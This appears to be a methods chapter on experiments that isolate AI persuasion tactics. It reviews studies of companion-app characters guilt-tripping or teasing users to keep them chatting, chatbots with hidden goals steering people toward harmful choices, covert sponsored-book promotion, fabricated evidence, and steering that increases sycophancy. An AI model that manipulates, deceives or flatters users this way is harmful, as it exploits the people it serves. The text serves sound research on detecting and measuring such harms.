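Adding guilt to the neutral chatbot raises signing by 6 percentage points. Removing guilt from the chatbot that uses both guilt and urgency lowers signing by only 1 point, because urgency alone persuades nearly everyone the two tactics persuade together. Let Y(g, u) be the signing rate, where g and u are 1 if the chatbot uses guilt and urgency, respectively, and 0 if it doesn't. The first effect is Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0) and the second is Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1). They are equal only if the effect of guilt doesn't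 depend on urgency. Tactics can also reinforce each other, in which case removing one from the full model has a larger effect than adding it to the neutral one. For example, a concrete plan for acting may have little effect on people who don't care about the cause but a large effect on people whom an emotional appeal has just moved.

The model may also replace one tactic with the other. Suppose it normally uses guilt and no urgency, but turns to urgency when its instructions forbid guilt. The signing rate is then 36% in both versions, and the experiment finds no effect. This ban on guilt does make no difference to signing, but it would be wrong to conclude that guilt doesn't work.

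A company deciding whether to ban guilt should test a model that is barred from using guilt but otherwise unrestricted, since its users will meet that version. A researcher who wants to know whether guilt can influence people should either add it to a neutral model or forbid both guilt and its likely substitutes. But a model instructed to use guilt may do so in every message, far more often than an ordinary chatbot would.

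How much of a tactic researchers can add or remove depends on how much the model already uses it. Asking for extra facts increased the effect by only about 2.3 points in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study, while forbidding facts reduced it by about 7 points in the conspiracy experiment. The topics and participants differed, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but we would expect a gap in this direction if ordinary models already rely heavily on facts.

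### Fixed text and rewritten messages

Researchers can avoid relying on the model to follow instructions by writing the text themselves. They write two versions of a message, one that uses guilt and one that doesn't, and show every user in an arm the same version. The tactic then appears in all of these messages in one arm and none in the other, and the versions differ in other ways only if the researchers introduce those differences.

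Fixed text, however, can't respond to what the user has said. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues compared live conversations with 200-word messages written by the same model. The conversations were 41% more persuasive in one test and 52% more persuasive in another with a different model. In a second experiment in *Just the Facts*, a single message tailored to the person's own reasons had about 79% of the full dialogue's effect (95% interval 58% to 101%). An experiment that uses only fixed messages may therefore test a weaker persuader than users would meet. One compromise is to let the model run the conversation but use fixed text at one point where it will fit almost any exchange, such as the opening or the final request.

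Another option is to have a second model edit each message before the user sees it. The editor removes any sentence that fits the rule for guilt and leaves the rest alone, so the draft's facts and general argument remain. But editors also make unintended changes. *RATE* (2024) addresses this problem for reward models, which score a model's replies during training. Comparing an original reply with a rewritten one mixes the effect of the intended change with those of accidental changes, such as to grammar and tone. The method therefore rewrites each reply twice, once to change the attribute being studied and once to change it back, and compares the two rewritten versions.

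The equivalent in an experiment with users is a placebo rewrite, in which the editor changes the wording but keeps the tactic. Suppose that 38% of users sign after talking with the unedited chatbot, 33% when the editor removes the guilt, and 36% when it rewords the messages but keeps the guilt. Comparing the first two figures suggests that guilt raises the signing rate by 5 percentage points. The placebo shows that editing alone lowers the rate by 2 points, which leaves 3 for guilt. The placebo also gives both edited arms the same delay while the editor works. The calculation assumes that editing itself lowers the rate equally in both arms, so the placebo should change about as many words as the real edit does.

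Rewriting works best on the first message, when both arms start from the same kind of draft. After that, users in the two arms reply to different texts, and the drafting model receives different conversation histories. If its earlier guilt appeals have been removed from that history, it may keep producing new ones. When a guilt appeal makes up the whole message, the editor has to invent a replacement, which brings back the problem of substitution.

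### Adjusting the model's internal activations

A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, called activations, which pass through a series of layers. A steering vector is another list of numbers that researchers add to the activations at one layer to push the model toward a behavior or away from it:

new activations = old activations + λv,

where v is the vector and λ is the dose. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual. The method requires access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial systems.

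*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) used steering to vary how much a chatbot sought a relationship with its user, for example by joking, claiming feelings or talking about itself. The chatbot ran on Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model whose internals are public. The researchers trained the steering vector on almost 16,000 examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. They trained 32 candidates and chose the one that best combined a strong effect on the behavior with coherent text.

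The vector gave finer control than written instructions. One unit of λ raised relationship-seeking by 2.39 points on a scale from 1 to 10. An equivalent step in the instructions raised it by 1.83 points in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by 0.78 in GPT-4o. The vector was also hard for users to override. When simulated users asked the chatbot to change its style midway through a conversation, scores moved by less than 0.25 points under steering and by 3.9 to 4.5 points under instructions. This matters in an experiment because a user who talks the model out of its instructions is no longer getting the assigned treatment. (Kirk and colleagues ran this test at λ = ±1.5, a stronger dose than any in their main trial, so the resistance there may have been weaker.)

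In a calibration study with 297 people, ratings of relationship-seeking rose steadily with the dose, while ratings of coherence showed no significant trend. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk with a chatbot every weekday for four weeks, at one of five doses between −1 and 1. At the end of each week, they rated how sad they were that the week's conversations were over. Users of the relationship-seeking versions gave ratings about 6 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than users of the relationship-avoiding versions.

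Attachment was highest at λ = 0.5 and lower at λ = 1. If researchers had tested only two versions, at 0 and 1, they would have missed the peak and underestimated how much the behavior can increase attachment. An ordinary chatbot already shows some warmth at λ = 0, whereas at λ = −1 it is actively cold and formal. After saying goodbye to the coldest version at the end of the trial, 15.8% of users felt worse, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at the other doses. The contrast between positive and negative doses therefore combines the effects of warmth and coldness. To remove a tactic by steering, researchers would have to find the dose at which labelers stop seeing it and check that the model hasn't started doing the opposite.

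The vector also made the model more sycophantic, or more likely to tell users what they want to hear. Its score on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5. This is a bundled change, in which an intervention intended to alter one tactic also alters another feature. Users may have grown attached because the chatbot sought a relationship or because it kept agreeing with them.

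Other attempts at steering have done more damage to the text. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), average coherence was 49.3 under steering and about 88 under prompting, and the relevance of the replies also fell by almost half. Steering can also move individual messages in the wrong direction. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), this happened to about half of the samples on the six sets of test questions where steering worked worst. Kirk and colleagues' careful selection and testing probably explain much of their success, and building a guilt vector would likely take similar work.

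### Checking what changed

The manipulation check is worth running twice, first on test conversations, to catch a faulty version before any participant uses it, and then on the real conversations, to catch behavior that the test users didn't provoke. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), which measured how steering one behavior affects 67 behaviors, used six sets of prompts because a side effect may not show up in every kind of conversation. A check on guilt should therefore include some users who refuse, some who hesitate and some who get angry. The labelers, whether people or models, should not know which arm a message comes from.

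The first thing to report is the tactic rate, the share of messages or conversations in each arm that contain the tactic. The ablation is strong if guilt falls from 60% of conversations to 5%, but if it falls only to 45%, the arms are so similar that finding no effect on users is weak evidence that guilt has none. Reporting the rate for the first message separately helps, because later messages depend partly on how the user reacted. For example, if a guilt appeal offends people, the model may apologize at length, and the longer conversation is then a result of the tactic, not a mistake in the ablation.

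The next things to measure are the length of the messages, the number of factual claims and their accuracy. Models can measure the last two fairly well. In a 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4o and professional fact-checkers assessed the same 198 messages, and their results had a correlation of 0.87 for the number of claims and 0.84 for accuracy. These measurements can reveal unintended changes. Asking a newer version of GPT-4o to argue from facts lowered the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%, so an arm meant to differ in the number of facts also differed in their accuracy.

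Researchers should measure warmth separately, using either labelers or users' ratings of how friendly and understanding the model seemed. They should also measure refusals, including conversations in which the model argues for the opposite side, because a model that refuses to persuade lacks much more than the tactic.

Researchers should decide in advance how large a gap between the two arms they can tolerate, perhaps 10% in length, and show that the real gap is smaller. The lack of a statistically significant difference doesn't show that the arms are alike, since few differences of any kind will be significant in a small pilot. If the check fails, researchers can correct the altered version and test it again before recruiting anyone.

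### An AI held to human speed and length

AI may be persuasive because it floods people with facts faster than any human could. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in their 2026 contest between AI and expert persuaders by adding an arm in which the AI had to match elite debaters' message length and speed. The debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds, while the AI had written 294 words and replied in under a second. In the added arm, the AI's targets were 51 words and 92 seconds.

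The delay was easy to impose, but the models followed the word limit only loosely, some writing too much and others too little. The researchers therefore reset each model's limit every day. If E is the target average, M the model's average so far and p the share of conversations already collected, the next day's limit was

(E − pM) / (1 − p).

If a model has averaged 60 words over the first 40% of conversations, its next limit is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words, which would bring the overall average back to 51. The constrained AI ended up at 55 words and 92 seconds. The method matches only the average message length, so participants on different days talked to models with different limits.

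The constrained AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation, down from about 37, and changed attitudes by 4.2 points less than the unconstrained AI (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 5.5). That made it as persuasive as elite debaters who had received extra coaching. Conversations lasted about as many turns in both arms, so the smaller effect didn't come from users leaving sooner.

This is good evidence that speed and length together gave the AI an advantage. It is weaker evidence that facts were the reason, because messages became shorter and slower at the same time. Users may have been less persuaded because they read fewer claims, or because they lost interest during waits of a minute and a half. Their ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 11.8 points on a 100-point scale, but they also felt less understood (by 6.8 points), enjoyed the conversation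 less (by 6.4), and found the AI more human (by 7.5). Hackenburg and colleagues favor the explanation that users read fewer claims, because the informational ratings fell most and because, across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, those who made more claims persuaded more. Adding one arm with short, fast messages and another with long, slow ones would have separated length from delay.

The short-reply arm in the conspiracy experiment suggests that shortening replies need not reduce debunking. Costello and colleagues cut the model's words by 52% and its claims by about a third, with no added delay. The 95% interval for the effect ran from 1.5 points less debunking than the baseline to 6.9 points more, which excludes a loss of 4.2 points. But the cut was milder than in the contest with debaters, where message length fell by 81% and claims by two thirds. A model may be able to cut a lot of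 padding before it has to cut important arguments.

### Truthful and invented evidence

Researchers have also tried to remove falsehoods from a model's arguments. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and randomly assigned them to a model that argued for or against it. Standard GPT-4o, with permission to invent evidence, raised belief by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.9 when it argued against it. In the next experiment, with 818 people, the researchers told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It then raised belief by only 4.55 points when it argued for the theory, but still lowered belief by 11 when it argued against it.

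Most of the manipulation check looks excellent. When the model promoted a theory, the average accuracy of its claims rose from 67.5 to 85.6 out of 100, and the share of clearly false claims fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. The model still wrote about 1,250 words per conversation and made about 12 checkable claims relevant to the theory. However, in 14.8% of the conversations where it should have promoted the theory, the model refused, and it often argued against the theory instead. Belief fell by an average of 14.4 points in those conversations.

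If 14.8% of conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points and the overall average was a rise of 4.55, the remaining conversations must have raised belief by an average of about 7.8 points. So of the 7.4 points by which the instruction reduced the effect, about 4 came from weaker persuasion and about 3 from the model not arguing its assigned side. This split is approximate because the model may have refused most often on the theories that were hardest to defend with true statements.

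The two experiments also recruited separate groups of people, whose average ages were 59 and 48, so participants were not randomly assigned to the truthful model. The difference between the groups is less likely to explain the drop because the debunking result stayed stable. For age to explain both results, younger people would have to be harder to persuade of a conspiracy theory but about equally easy to talk out of one.

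In their 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether adding falsehoods makes a model more persuasive. They told one version of Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information when arguing about British politics, and compared it with the same model under the ordinary instruction to use facts. The fabricating version was 0.73 points less persuasive, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.157). That p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of about −1.7 to 0.3 points, so the instruction to fabricate almost certainly didn't help much.

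This comparison is a weak test of whether fabrication itself helps, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, or half a false claim in a conversation with 20 claims. So few additional false claims could hardly have changed the average effect, even if each one were quite persuasive. Across the study's other conditions, Hackenburg and colleagues also found no sign that inaccurate claims added persuasion once they accounted for the total number of claims. This is better evidence that inventing facts brings little benefit, although they did not directly randomize the number of false claims.

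The choice of topic may explain why being truthful made the model much less persuasive in one study, while fabrication made it no more persuasive in the other. Fact-checking rated 91% of the conspiracy theories as false, so a model that promotes them without lying has little good evidence to use. Most political questions have true arguments on both sides, and a model that can produce dozens of them has less need to make any up.

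## Randomized studies with real users

Researchers can randomly assign users to two versions of a chatbot that differ in one tactic. They can still lose the benefit of random assignment, most often by choosing, after the conversations end, whose data to keep.

### From recruitment to debriefing

The 2025 UK study by Hackenburg and colleagues, with 76,977 participants and 707 political issues, used a procedure that would suit a test of almost any tactic. People on Prolific first had to pass a short writing test. This screening can't distort the comparison between arms, because it happens before people are assigned to one. The consent form told participants that they might talk with an AI model.

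If a tactic could distress people, researchers can also use recruitment to protect them. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, accepted only people without a current physical or mental illness, so their results may not apply to the people whom manipulation would hurt most.

Next, the UK participants rated their agreement with a political position on three scales from 0 to 100 and explained their view in their own words. Questions asked before a treatment can prime people to react differently to it, while answers given afterward may already reflect it. Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs*, work out limits on both biases for traits that researchers use to divide participants into subgroups. One design they analyze randomizes whether each participant answers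 before or after the treatment. But researchers have to measure a starting attitude before the conversation, because the conversation may change it.

The software randomly assigned each participant a version of the model only after this. Participants talked with it for two to ten turns. They earned their full fee after two turns but stayed for seven on average, or about nine minutes. Sabour and colleagues required at least ten turns. A high minimum makes users more likely to encounter the tactic, but it also keeps them in conversations they might have left in real life.

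Right after the conversation, the UK participants answered the same three questions again and received a debriefing. When a study has steered people toward something bad for them, the debriefing should correct it. Sabour and colleagues told participants which option had been best in each scenario and why the others could do harm. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, the researchers told shoppers which books the chatbot had promoted and asked again whether they wanted to keep their book or take a dollar. The share who kept it fell by about 5 percentage points in each arm where the chatbot tried to persuade, and by a statistically insignificant 1.2 points among people who used an ordinary search page.

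### Keeping the groups that chance created

The analysis should compare everyone assigned to one arm with everyone assigned to the other, whatever happened in their conversations. Statisticians call the result the intention-to-treat effect. The comparison should include people who left after one message and conversations in which the model never used guilt, because removing them can create an apparent effect where there is none or reverse the direction of a real one.

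In a hypothetical experiment, 1,000 users talk to a chatbot that uses guilt and 1,000 talk to one that doesn't. The guilt doesn't change anyone's decision about signing a petition, but it annoys 200 people who were never going to sign, and they close the chat early.

| | Without guilt | With guilt |
|---|---|---|
| Users in the arm | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Users who leave early | 0 | 200 |
| Users who sign | 500 | 500 |
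| Signing rate among all users | 50% | 50% |
| Signing rate among users who finish | 50% | 62.5% |

An analyst who keeps only the people who finished will report that guilt raises signing by 12.5 points. Let F(1) be 1 if a user would finish a conversation with guilt, and F(0) be 1 if the same user would finish one without it. The analyst has estimated

E[Y(1) | F(1) = 1] − E[Y(0) | F(0) = 1],

which compares two different kinds of people unless guilt has no influence on who finishes. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) illustrates the problem with a treatment that saves lives. The treatment keeps more of the weak patients alive, so its survivors may look sicker than the survivors in the control group.

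Deleting conversations in which the tactic failed to appear causes a similar error. Suppose that half of the users in each arm are willing and half are reluctant. As in the earlier invented example, 80% of willing users and 20% of reluctant ones sign when the model doesn't use guilt, and guilt raises both rates by 5 points. The model in the guilt arm is told to use guilt, but it does so with all 500 reluctant users and only 100 of the 500 willing ones. If the analyst deletes the other 400 conversations, 210 of the remaining 600 users sign, or 35%, compared with 50% in the arm without guilt. Guilt then appears to lower the signing rate by 15 points, even though it raises the rate in both groups. With all 1,000 users included, the guilt arm has 530 signatures, or 53%, a gain of 3 points.

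Those 3 points are the effect of instructing the model to use guilt. They are smaller than the effect of guilt itself because adherence was incomplete, meaning that the model did not always use the tactic when its instructions called for it. Researchers can correct for this by dividing by the difference in how often guilt appeared:

(53% − 50%) / (60% − 0%) = 5 percentage points.

The correction is valid only if the instruction doesn't affect user behavior in conversations where guilt doesn't appear. If it also makes the model pushier with everyone, dividing by 0.6 exaggerates the effect of guilt.

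Attention checks raise the same problem. Nakamura and Imai (2026), in *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks*, discuss an experiment that gave people ten tips for spotting false news and then asked three comprehension questions. About 82% answered each question correctly, but only 66% answered all three correctly. Many of the others had probably understood some of the tips, so they shouldn't be treated as if they had seen none. Nakamura and Imai's method combines three imperfect checks to estimate how many people a treatment reached and how it affected them. It requires the errors in the three checks to be unrelated, given people's background and whether the treatment reached them. In the false-news experiment, the estimated effect on people the treatment reached was larger than the effect on everyone, but smaller than the figure from simple division. The same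 method could estimate how the guilt appeal affects users who read it.

In *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) warn that scholars often drop people without realizing it, and that controlling statistically for something the treatment could have changed also distorts the estimate. The control for tone in the charity conversations had this problem because it included replies made after the guilt appeal.

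### Starting attitudes, dropouts and repeated tests

Adjusting for something measured before the random draw is safe and makes the estimate more precise. Hackenburg and colleagues used a regression of this form:

final attitude = a + τ × arm + b × starting attitude + error,

where arm is 1 for the tactic and 0 for the comparison, and τ is the estimated effect. If r is the correlation between starting and final attitudes within an arm, the adjustment multiplies the standard error by about √(1 − r²). With r = 0.8, the standard error falls by 40%. Simply subtracting the first rating from the second multiplies it by √(2 − 2r), which is nearly as good when r is 0.8 but makes the estimate noisier than no adjustment at all when r is below 0.5. The regression is therefore the safer choice.

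Neither method helps with people who never give a final rating. In the UK study, between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants dropped out after assignment, with some evidence that the rate differed between arms. Hackenburg and colleagues replaced each missing rating with the person's starting attitude and repeated their analyses, and the main results barely changed. This is a fairly weak test because it assumes that those who left had not changed their attitudes, whereas someone who quit in irritation may have moved away from the model's position. In the worst case, if 3% of ratings are missing from each of two arms, the difference between the arms could lie anywhere within a 6-point range on a 100-point scale. The actual error is unlikely to be that large, but even a low dropout rate deserves attention when the tactics differ by only 2 points.

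When the outcome is an action such as signing, researchers can count everyone who left without signing as a non-signer. The petition experiments counted only participants who finished, so if persuasion drove away people who weren't going to sign, the reported gains are too large. Including everyone who left would correct this.

Studies of tactics also often have many arms, and each comparison adds a chance of a false positive. With ten independent comparisons at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, if no tactic works. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. The shopping experiments compared five arms in all ten pairs, and Salvi and colleagues used a less strict method that accounts for the overlap between pairs. This method simulates how large the biggest of the ten differences would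 be by chance. It raised the p-value for the effect of adding a "Sponsored" label from 0.10 to 0.47, while Bonferroni would have raised it to 1.

Preregistration means that, before collecting data, researchers file a public plan specifying the main outcome, comparisons, exclusion rules and analysis. This stops them from choosing whichever outcome happened to work. It also leaves a record of failed predictions. For example, Salvi and colleagues predicted that people who shopped by chat would keep their book more often than people who used search, but reported that they did not. They also reported replacing the planned logistic regression with a linear one, which gave virtually identical results. However, preregistration doesn't fix a poorly chosen comparison, such as one with a flawed control.

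### Goodbyes to a companion app

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) detected tactics and then tested them. Companion apps offer characters that act as a friend or romantic partner, and many of their makers earn more when users stay longer. De Freitas and colleagues wanted to know how the apps respond when users say goodbye, which happened in between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations in logs from three chatbots.

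De Freitas and colleagues audited six apps, using GPT-4o to simulate the user. In each conversation, it exchanged four pairs of messages with a character and then sent a goodbye message. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and labeled them by hand. Five of the apps used an emotional tactic in 37.4% of their replies overall, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did. The audit showed that the tactics were common, but it couldn't show that they keep people talking, because the user was simulated.

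De Freitas and colleagues recruited 1,178 people online and excluded 17, leaving 1,161. Each participant chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, which ran on GPT-4. They then saw a pop-up with instructions to choose one of three goodbyes and send it. Jessie replied with a fixed message that depended on the participant's experimental arm. After that, participants could press a button to end the conversation or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

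| Arm | Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterward | Extra seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Wishes the user a calm and peaceful day | 0.23 | 16 |
| Emotional neglect | Begs the user to stay because it exists only for them | 0.93 | 42 |
| Premature exit | Asks whether the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 |
| Pressure to respond | Complains that it didn't get an answer | 1.46 | 55 |
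| Coercive restraint | Grabs the user's arm and forbids them to go | 1.59 | 63 |
| Fear of missing out | "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 3.60 | 98 |

All five tactics led to more messages, more words and more time than the control. The highest p-value among these 15 comparisons was 0.001, so all of them would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction. The paper describes the largest increase as 14-fold, but that ratio is high partly because people in the control arm wrote almost nothing. The difference of about three and a half messages is easier to interpret.

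The experiment also measured the effect of each tactic, which the audit could not. Telling users that they were leaving too soon was the most common tactic in the apps, appearing in 128 of the 374 manipulative replies, but it was one of the two weakest in the experiment. Fear of missing out appeared in only 58 replies but had by far the largest effect. A regulator who ranked the tactics by frequency would have misjudged which ones affect users most.

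De Freitas and colleagues excluded 17 people after the treatment, based on two comprehension questions at the end. These exclusions hardly matter, because even if all 17 people had been in the fear-of-missing-out arm and had sent nothing, that arm's average would still be about 3.3 messages. The risk of bias was greater in a later study, in which people read a short exchange and judged the company behind it. The researchers excluded 49 of 1,186 people, and one of the questions asked what the chatbot had replied. A plea not to be abandoned is probably easier to remember than "Okay. That's all for now", so the exclusion rate may have differed between arms.

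### What the control message leaves open

The experiment is good evidence that these five messages produce more replies than this particular goodbye. It is less clear whether guilt or fear of missing out was the reason.

The control message answers the user's goodbye with a friendly goodbye, which leaves the user nothing to reply to. The other messages contain a question, a demand or an announcement that something is still to come, and people tend to reply to these whether or not they are manipulative. De Freitas and colleagues read 50 conversations from each tactic arm in which the user had kept writing. In the fear-of-missing-out arm, every one of these users showed curiosity, often by asking what the one more thing was, and their messages averaged fewer than five words. Much of the effect could come from ordinary manners, since it would be odd to leave just after someone has said they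 want to tell you something.

A follow-up experiment with 1,160 people found the same advantage for fear of missing out whether the preceding chat lasted 5 or 15 minutes. The repeated result makes a chance finding very unlikely, but the experiment again used a neutral goodbye for comparison, so it can't rule out this explanation. The study of opinions about the company used a cooler control message, but its participants only read the exchange and couldn't reply.

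Users who send more messages also haven't necessarily changed their minds about leaving. In the 250 conversations that De Freitas and colleagues coded, 75.4% of users said again that they were leaving. Some were polite, and others told Jessie that it was creepy. A user who writes "I'm leaving now" three times adds three messages to the total without showing uptake, which would mean choosing to stay. The 75.4% covers only people who wrote at least once more, and the tactics influenced who did. It therefore doesn't measure the share of all users who wanted to leave, and differences between arms in this percentage are not causal effects.

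GPT-4 wrote Jessie's replies after the fixed message, and in at least one conversation it kept pleading. The totals therefore include the effect of those replies as well as the fixed message. This doesn't bias the comparison between arms, but it means the effect can't be attributed to the fixed message alone.

To separate guilt from the invitation to reply, an experiment needs four arms.

| | Closes the conversation | Invites a reply |
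|---|---|---|
| No tactic | "Goodbye, and take care." | "Goodbye! Any plans for tonight?" |
| Guilt | "I'll be lonely without you. Goodbye." | "I'll be lonely without you. Must you go?" |

The effect of guilt is the difference between the two rows within a column. The original experiment in effect compared the top left cell with the bottom right. Suppose users sent an average of 0.2 messages after the plain goodbye, 0.8 after the friendly question, 0.3 after the closing guilt message and 0.9 after the guilt message with a question. The original comparison would have given 0.7 messages as the effect of guilt, when guilt added only 0.1 and the question added 0.6.

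Fear of missing out needs a different control because the tactic relies on holding something back. In one arm, Jessie could say it has one more thing to tell the user. In another, it could tell them right away, for example by saying it enjoyed hearing about their dog, and then ask a question about the dog. Both messages would invite an answer, but only the first would withhold information.

All of these arms should also use a better measure of staying, such as whether the user is still chatting two minutes later and hasn't said again that they want to leave. Labelers who don't know which arm a participant was in can code this for everyone, scoring those who left at once as zero, which avoids selecting people by whether they replied.

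### Several wordings for each tactic

Even with better controls, the experiment would test each tactic with only one sentence. The nearly 200 people who saw a guilt message all saw the same one, about existing only for the user. A gentler appeal might have kept more people, or a more desperate one might have driven them away. The usual error bars show how much the result would vary with different people, but not with a different message.

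Suppose that the true effects of different guilt messages vary around their average with a standard deviation of s. If researchers pick K of them at random, the choice of wording alone adds a typical error of

s / √K,

however many people take part. If s is half a message, then a single wording leaves an error of 0.5 and 20 wordings leave one of 0.11. With an error of 0.5 for each tactic, the gap between emotional neglect (0.93 messages) and coercive restraint (1.59) could easily come from which sentence the researchers happened to choose. The lead of fear of missing out is too large to dismiss in this way.

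De Freitas and colleagues took their messages from the audit, a good source because the apps really used them. The audit supplied 79 examples of emotional neglect and 58 of fear of missing out. An experiment could draw 20 at random from each category, remove those that make sense only in their original conversation, and show each of the rest to ten people. This takes hardly more participants than showing one message to 200. The control also needs several wordings, because with only one, a difference between the groups could come from the peculiarities of that goodbye rather than from the tactic.

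The analysis should treat the wordings as a sample, just as it does the people. The simplest way is to calculate the average outcome for each wording and compare the 20 averages for guilt with the 20 for the control. If guilt has a larger effect only because of two or three unusually powerful messages, this comparison will show it.

### Eight strategies in one experiment

A model that writes its own messages words them differently in every conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues relied on this in the UK study when they randomly gave the model one of eight prompts. The basic prompt only told it to be as persuasive as possible. Six others each asked for one strategy: facts and evidence, stories, appeals to the listener's moral values, evidence that other people agree, the techniques of parliamentary debate, or deep canvassing, in which the model first draws out the person's own views. The last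 prompt described all six strategies and let the model choose.

The facts prompt had the largest effect, the 10.60 points reported earlier, compared with 8.34 for the basic prompt (95% interval for the difference, 1.84 to 2.75 points). The next best prompt beat the basic one by 1.37 points. These differences are small, but they are large enough relative to their standard errors to remain statistically significant after any correction for seven comparisons.

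The moral appeals and deep canvassing did significantly worse than the basic prompt, but this doesn't show that they put people off. An instruction to concentrate on one strategy may have left less room for the facts that the basic prompt allowed. The study also tested each strategy with only one set of instructions, whereas the petition experiments drew prompts at random.

Hackenburg and colleagues randomized the strategy independently of the other features they were testing, such as which model was used and whether the model received information about the participant. This factorial design let them test several features on the same participants. Giving the model personal information, for example, added 0.43 points on average. But averages can hide differences between models. The prompt asking for facts gave a larger advantage to GPT-4.5 and a newer version of GPT-4o than to an older GPT-4o.

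### Adding tactics to a hidden goal

The experiment by Sabour and colleagues shows that the most striking comparison can easily be the wrong one for judging a tactic. They had 233 people discuss hypothetical decisions with one of three chatbots, all running on GPT-4o. In the financial scenarios people chose things like a fitness tracker, and in the emotional ones they chose how to handle problems such as a conflict with a friend. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones.

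The neutral chatbot tried to help. The manipulative chatbot had a hidden goal of steering the person toward a particular harmful option, and its prompt promised 100 points for success. The third chatbot had the same goal and promised points, plus a list of established manipulation tactics, such as guilt trips and urgency.

| Chatbot | Financial: shifts to a harmful option | Emotional: shifts to a harmful option |
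|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Manipulative | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Manipulative with listed tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

These figures come from the paper's results section. The abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two financial figures, which would make the gap smaller but still large.

The comparison with the neutral chatbot shows that a model with a harmful goal can lead people to worse choices, but it doesn't test the tactics because the goal changed too. Only the last two rows isolate the effect of the list of tactics, and the difference between them is close to zero. The data support Sabour and colleagues' conclusion that a hidden goal is enough to do harm.

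The study was too small to rule out that the tactics work. Each group had only about 40 people, who made three decisions each. Even if those decisions were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −14 to 11 percentage points in the financial scenarios, and it would be much the same in the emotional ones. The tactics could have added 10 points without the study detecting it.

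The two manipulative chatbots may also have behaved alike. GPT-4o could flatter or rush people without being given a list of tactics, and nothing prevented it from doing so. Counting the tactics in both arms would show how far they differed. In the arm with the list, the chatbot mostly tried to make people feel good. Guilt trips made up 2.4% of its replies in financial scenarios and 5.1% in emotional ones, so this arm was not mainly a test of guilt.

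Sabour and colleagues also disqualified 19 of the 252 people who completed the study, for not following its guidelines. If a manipulative chatbot irritated some people into answering carelessly, the exclusions may have removed people it had failed to persuade. So few exclusions could not explain a 30-point gap, but they could easily hide or create a gap of a few points between the two manipulative chatbots.

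### Persuasion, labels and concealment in a bookshop

In the shopping experiments, Salvi and colleagues kept the task the same and varied what the chatbot tried to do and what it disclosed. The 2,012 participants each chose an e-book from a catalog of 5,495. The software made a random fifth of the books on display "sponsored", so the sponsored books differed in quality from the rest only by chance, and a person uninfluenced by the promotion would choose one about 20% of the time.

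| Arm | Month in 2026 | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | January | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first | January | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | January | 61.2% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with labels and a warning | February | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | February | 40.7% |

Salvi and colleagues placed both attention checks before the shopping task, so excluding people who failed them did not undo the randomization. They also randomly assigned the chat users to one of five leading models and found no significant differences between the models within any arm.

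The search page and the chatbot that only placed sponsored books first gave similar results, so the chat format by itself seems to have mattered little. Telling the chatbot to persuade raised the rate by 34.4 points over placement alone. Part of this increase may not be due to persuasion, because the persuading chatbot also wrote new descriptions, while people in the placement arm saw the catalog's own. An arm in which the chatbot writes a fair description of every book would show how much of the increase comes from having a personal recommendation at all.

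The 95% interval for the labels' effect, corrected for ten comparisons, runs from a drop of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8. A 15-point drop would matter a great deal to a regulator, so the lack of a significant difference is only weak evidence that labels are useless. The arms also ran about three weeks apart, and nobody who signed up in January could have been assigned to the labeled arm. Because recruitment and the task were the same, a large difference between the two groups is unlikely, but a difference of a few points is quite possible.

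Concealment lowered the rate by 20.5 points compared with open persuasion, too large a difference to be explained by the change of month. The rate was also 14.8 points lower than in the labeled arm, which ran at the same time. People noticed the bias less often as well: 14.6% reported some, compared with 22.3% under open persuasion. But the instruction to avoid being noticed also told the chatbot to describe all the books at similar length. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer than the others under open persuasion, but only 29 words longer under concealment. The chatbot also tailored its descriptions to the reader less often under concealment. Two more arms, one where the chatbot is told to keep lengths equal but not to hide its intent, and one where it is told only to hide its intent, would show whether hiding the intent weakened the persuasion or whether the chatbot simply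 had less room to favor one book.

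## Separating the tactic from whatever changed along with it

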